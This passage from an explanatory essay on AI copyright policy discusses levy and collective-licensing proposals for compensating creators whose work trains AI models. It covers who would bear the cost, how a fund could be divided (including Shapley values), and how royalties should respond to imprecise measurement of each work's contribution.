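| Open Future | EU revenue from access to AI models | Mostly creators and rightsholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers; a fixed share for libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media |
| India's working paper | AI companies' revenue | Registered rightsholders |
| Creative Commons | A levy with no base specified | A fund for openly available information |

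A volunteer who edits Wikipedia would get nothing directly from any of these proposals, though Open Future's fund could support Wikipedia itself. A professional songwriter would do best under the Indian proposal, in which none of the money would go to libraries or museums.

The Indian proposal is still a working paper, not a bill. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) lists *ANI Media v. OpenAI* as a decision that training is fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use. If that position stands, Indian creators are unlikely to be paid for the use of their work in training unless the legislature requires it.

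Some rightsholders reject levies on principle. Stephens (2026), in *Litigation vs. Licensing for AI Training*, compares such funds to compensating farmers for stolen crops on terms set by the government. He argues that the threat of lawsuits makes AI companies negotiate, and that a compulsory scheme would remove that threat. This argument is stronger for companies that can afford to sue, such as News Corp, than for illustrators who can't afford to.

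International copyright treaties are a further obstacle. They allow exceptions only in special cases that don't conflict with the normal use of a work or unreasonably harm its owner's legitimate interests. A compulsory licence for almost everything on the web may not count as a special case. Wolters Kluwer sees a dilemma, because a licence narrow enough to comply would probably cover only the copying done in training. An AI company would still be liable if its chatbot reproduced song lyrics, as happened in the Munich case against OpenAI.

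### Could anyone run such a scheme?

RightsTech's *Copyright and AI* (2024) quotes Samuelson as saying that her "greatest doubts" about collective licensing for AI concern its feasibility. She developed these doubts in a 2026 paper. According to the summary in *At the boundary*, the introduction to a journal's special feature on law and AI, the paper considers compulsory payments and levies on commercial AI and stresses their prohibitive transaction costs.

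In her 2025 lecture, she points out that potential claimants include everyone who has ever posted anything online, and that ownership records are incomplete. Outside music, the United States lacks collecting societies with the rights and data to license on this scale. Nobody knows how much each work contributes to a general-purpose model. She concludes that running the system would probably cost far more than it paid out.

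How serious this problem is depends on how many people can claim. Suppose a levy raises €500 million a year, and checking and paying each claim costs €8. With 50 million claimants, each is due €10, and administration takes €400 million. With one million professional creators, each is due €500, and administration takes only €8 million. Limiting payments to registered professionals makes a levy workable, but it excludes most of the people whose writing trained the models.

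Samuelson also draws on past failures. Under a proposed settlement with authors and publishers over its book scanning, Google would have paid $60 a book and given 63 per cent of later revenue to a registry for copyright owners, but a court rejected the deal. When the US Copyright Office later proposed a collective licence for a digital book database, most responses were negative.

An American levy on digital audio recorders became law in 1992, but computer makers had lobbied to keep hard drives out of it. People soon copied music on computers, and the levy raised little. An AI levy could fail in a similar way if it covers only revenue from selling access to models. Google, for example, earns money from AI Overviews through advertising on its search pages, not by selling access to the model that writes them. Open Future plans to treat some uses as "deemed model access", but hasn't decided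 how to measure them.

In *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, Stephens responds to an earlier version of Samuelson's argument by predicting that collective licensing will come anyway, as it did for music and photocopying. Following economists convened by the US Copyright Office, he suggests that a fund could use a work's revenue as a rough measure of its value. His examples from early 2025 give his prediction only limited support, because the American and Australian licences he cites let businesses use copyrighted material in AI tools internally but did not cover training.

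Sag argues that even a body like ASCAP, which collects royalties for American songwriters, couldn't do the same for AI. A radio station can list the songs it played, but a chatbot's answer doesn't come with a list of the works that shaped it. This objection applies more to dividing the money than to collecting it, because a charge on total revenue can be collected without tracing individual works.

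### Who ends up paying?

A company that pays a levy may recover some of it from its customers. Suppose 40 million people would use a chatbot if it were free, and each €1 on the monthly price reduces that number by one million. Suppose also that a levy takes 10 per cent of the company's revenue.

| Market | Price before | Price after | Levy per subscriber | Borne by subscriber | Borne by company |
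|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many rivals, each subscriber costs €18 to serve | €18 | €20 | €2 | €2 | €0 |
| One company, each subscriber costs €18 to serve | €29 | €30 | €3 | €1 | €2 |
| One company, no cost per subscriber | €20 | €20 | €2 | €0 | €2 |

If intense competition has already pushed the price down to a cost of €18, companies must raise it to €20 to cover a levy of a tenth of revenue. A company with no rivals or running costs would charge the price that brings in the most revenue. Since the levy takes a tenth of revenue at any price, that price would stay the same and the company would bear the whole levy. Real chatbots are expensive to run and have several competitors, so users would probably bear a substantial part of the levy.

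In his study for the European Parliament, Christian Peukert concludes that users bear most of the cost of copyright royalties, so he judges each policy by its effect on them as well as on creators. In his simulations, a compulsory licence with a royalty set by an independent authority does best under most assumptions, because AI companies keep access to existing works and the royalties pay for new ones. An opt-out without payment does worst, because it takes works away from AI companies and gives creators no money for new ones.

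In the example with many rivals, the levy raises €40 million a month from the 20 million remaining subscribers. Users lose €2 million more than that, or €42 million, because another two million people give up a service that was worth slightly more to them than its old price. If administration costs 15 per cent of the money raised, creators receive €34 million. Total surplus then falls by €8 million a month, unless the payments lead to new work whose value exceeds the cost of making it by at least that much.

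As with training fees, this is likely only if the money rewards new work and not just old catalogues. Peukert's results also depend on figures that nobody has measured well, including how much fresh data improves AI and how much more creators produce when they are paid. And he assumes lean administration, which Samuelson doubts.

A levy on a percentage of revenue, like the fixed fee that a data intermediary might charge, gives AI companies no reason to leave works out of training. It also avoids payment before training, which the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben warns in *Win-Win* could impede innovation. A start-up that trains a model and finds no customers would owe nothing under a revenue levy, but it would already have paid for licences bought in advance. However, Luo and colleagues found that sharing revenue may have the side effect of raising the price of human works on a platform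 that sells them alongside AI output.

### Equal shares, use or contribution?

Once the money is in a fund, someone has to divide it. Suppose an AI music company trains a model on the songs of two songwriters, Ada and Ben. The company would earn 60 a month if it used only Ada's songs and 40 if it used only Ben's. Using both, it earns 80 rather than 100, because the model learns some of the same things from both. For simplicity, assume the full 80 goes into the fund.

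Equal shares are the cheapest to administer, but a songwriter with one forgotten song gets as much as one with a long career. A fund can instead pay by use, for example by how many of each songwriter's songs are in the training data. If the data includes 10 songs by Ada and 30 by Ben, Ben gets three times as much as Ada, even if her songs are worth more to the model. Paying by streams or sales would favour popular songwriters.

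Paying by contribution is harder to define. Without Ada's songs, the model would earn 40 less, and without Ben's it would earn 20 less. Paying them these amounts leaves 20 unassigned, because the model could earn that part with either songwriter's songs alone. If their songs were interchangeable, removing one songwriter's work wouldn't reduce the model's earnings, so both would get nothing.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this problem by averaging what each songwriter adds over every order in which they could join. If Ada joins first, she adds 60 and Ben adds 20. If Ben joins first, each adds 40. Ada therefore receives 50 and Ben receives 30.

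| Way of dividing the 80 | Ada | Ben | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Number of songs | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Loss if the songwriter left | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 50 | 30 | 0 |

The Shapley value always divides the whole amount and gives two interchangeable songwriters equal payments, but it can reward cheating. If Ada uploads copies of her songs under a second name and the fund counts that name as a third songwriter, her two accounts together receive 53.3 and Ben's payment falls to 26.7.

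It also measures only how much the songs helped the AI company. If AI songs took most of Ben's customers and none of Ada's, Ada would still get the larger payment.

Calculating each songwriter's contribution exactly requires knowing what the model would earn with every possible combination of songwriters. Two songwriters make four combinations, counting the one with neither, but twenty make more than a million. A company would have to train another model for each combination, so in practice it has to estimate contributions with faster, less accurate methods.

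### When the measurement is poor

In *What's a Credit Worth*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask how these errors should affect a musician's contract. In their framework, an AI music company pays each musician a fixed fee plus a percentage of the revenue that the company's measurements attribute to the musician's catalogue. If the measurements are poor, the musician's income rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the music.

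They call the key quantity informativeness. It is the average increase in a catalogue's true contribution when its measured contribution rises by one unit. Perfect measurements have an informativeness of 1, and pure noise has an informativeness of 0. The recommended royalty rate is

informativeness / risk aversion,

but never below 0 or above 100 per cent. Risk aversion describes how strongly the musician prefers a steady income.

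For a musician with a risk aversion of 2, the recommended royalty is 50 per cent if the measurements are perfect. If the errors vary as much as the true contributions do, informativeness is 0.5 and the royalty falls to 25 per cent. If the variance of the errors is nine times as large, informativeness is 0.1 and the royalty is 5 per cent, so nearly all of the payment has to come from the fixed fee.

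This formula assumes that somebody, perhaps a regulator, wants payments to follow contributions. A company that maximised its profit would offer no royalty, even if it could measure contributions fairly well. Musicians who dislike risk would accept an uncertain royalty only if it paid more on average than a fixed fee, and the company would gain nothing from paying the extra.

To test existing measurement methods, Zhang and colleagues trained an audio model on the catalogues of 22 musicians. They found each catalogue's true contribution by training the model without it, and compared this with estimates from two faster methods. One method's scores tended to fall when the true contribution rose for six of the musicians, and the other's did so for three. Fixed fees were best for nearly all the musicians. A second experiment, with 100 catalogues of written melodies and harmonies, led to the same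 conclusion.

The methods often agreed on the ranking of musicians, but their scores differed by orders of magnitude. Although a ranking shows whose music mattered most, a royalty depends on the score itself, so the choice of method could decide whether a musician receives €10 or €1,000. The models in these experiments were also much smaller than commercial ones, whose training data include far more musicians to tell apart.

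Fixed fees avoid these errors, but the company still has to set the amount. In the framework, it offers each musician just enough to make licensing as attractive as refusing. A singer who could earn €10,000 a year independently would need a fee of at least that much. If AI songs draw away her listeners and cut those earnings to €6,000, she will accept €6,000. The more AI music displaces her own, the less the company has to pay her, unless a collecting society or a law sets a higher minimum.
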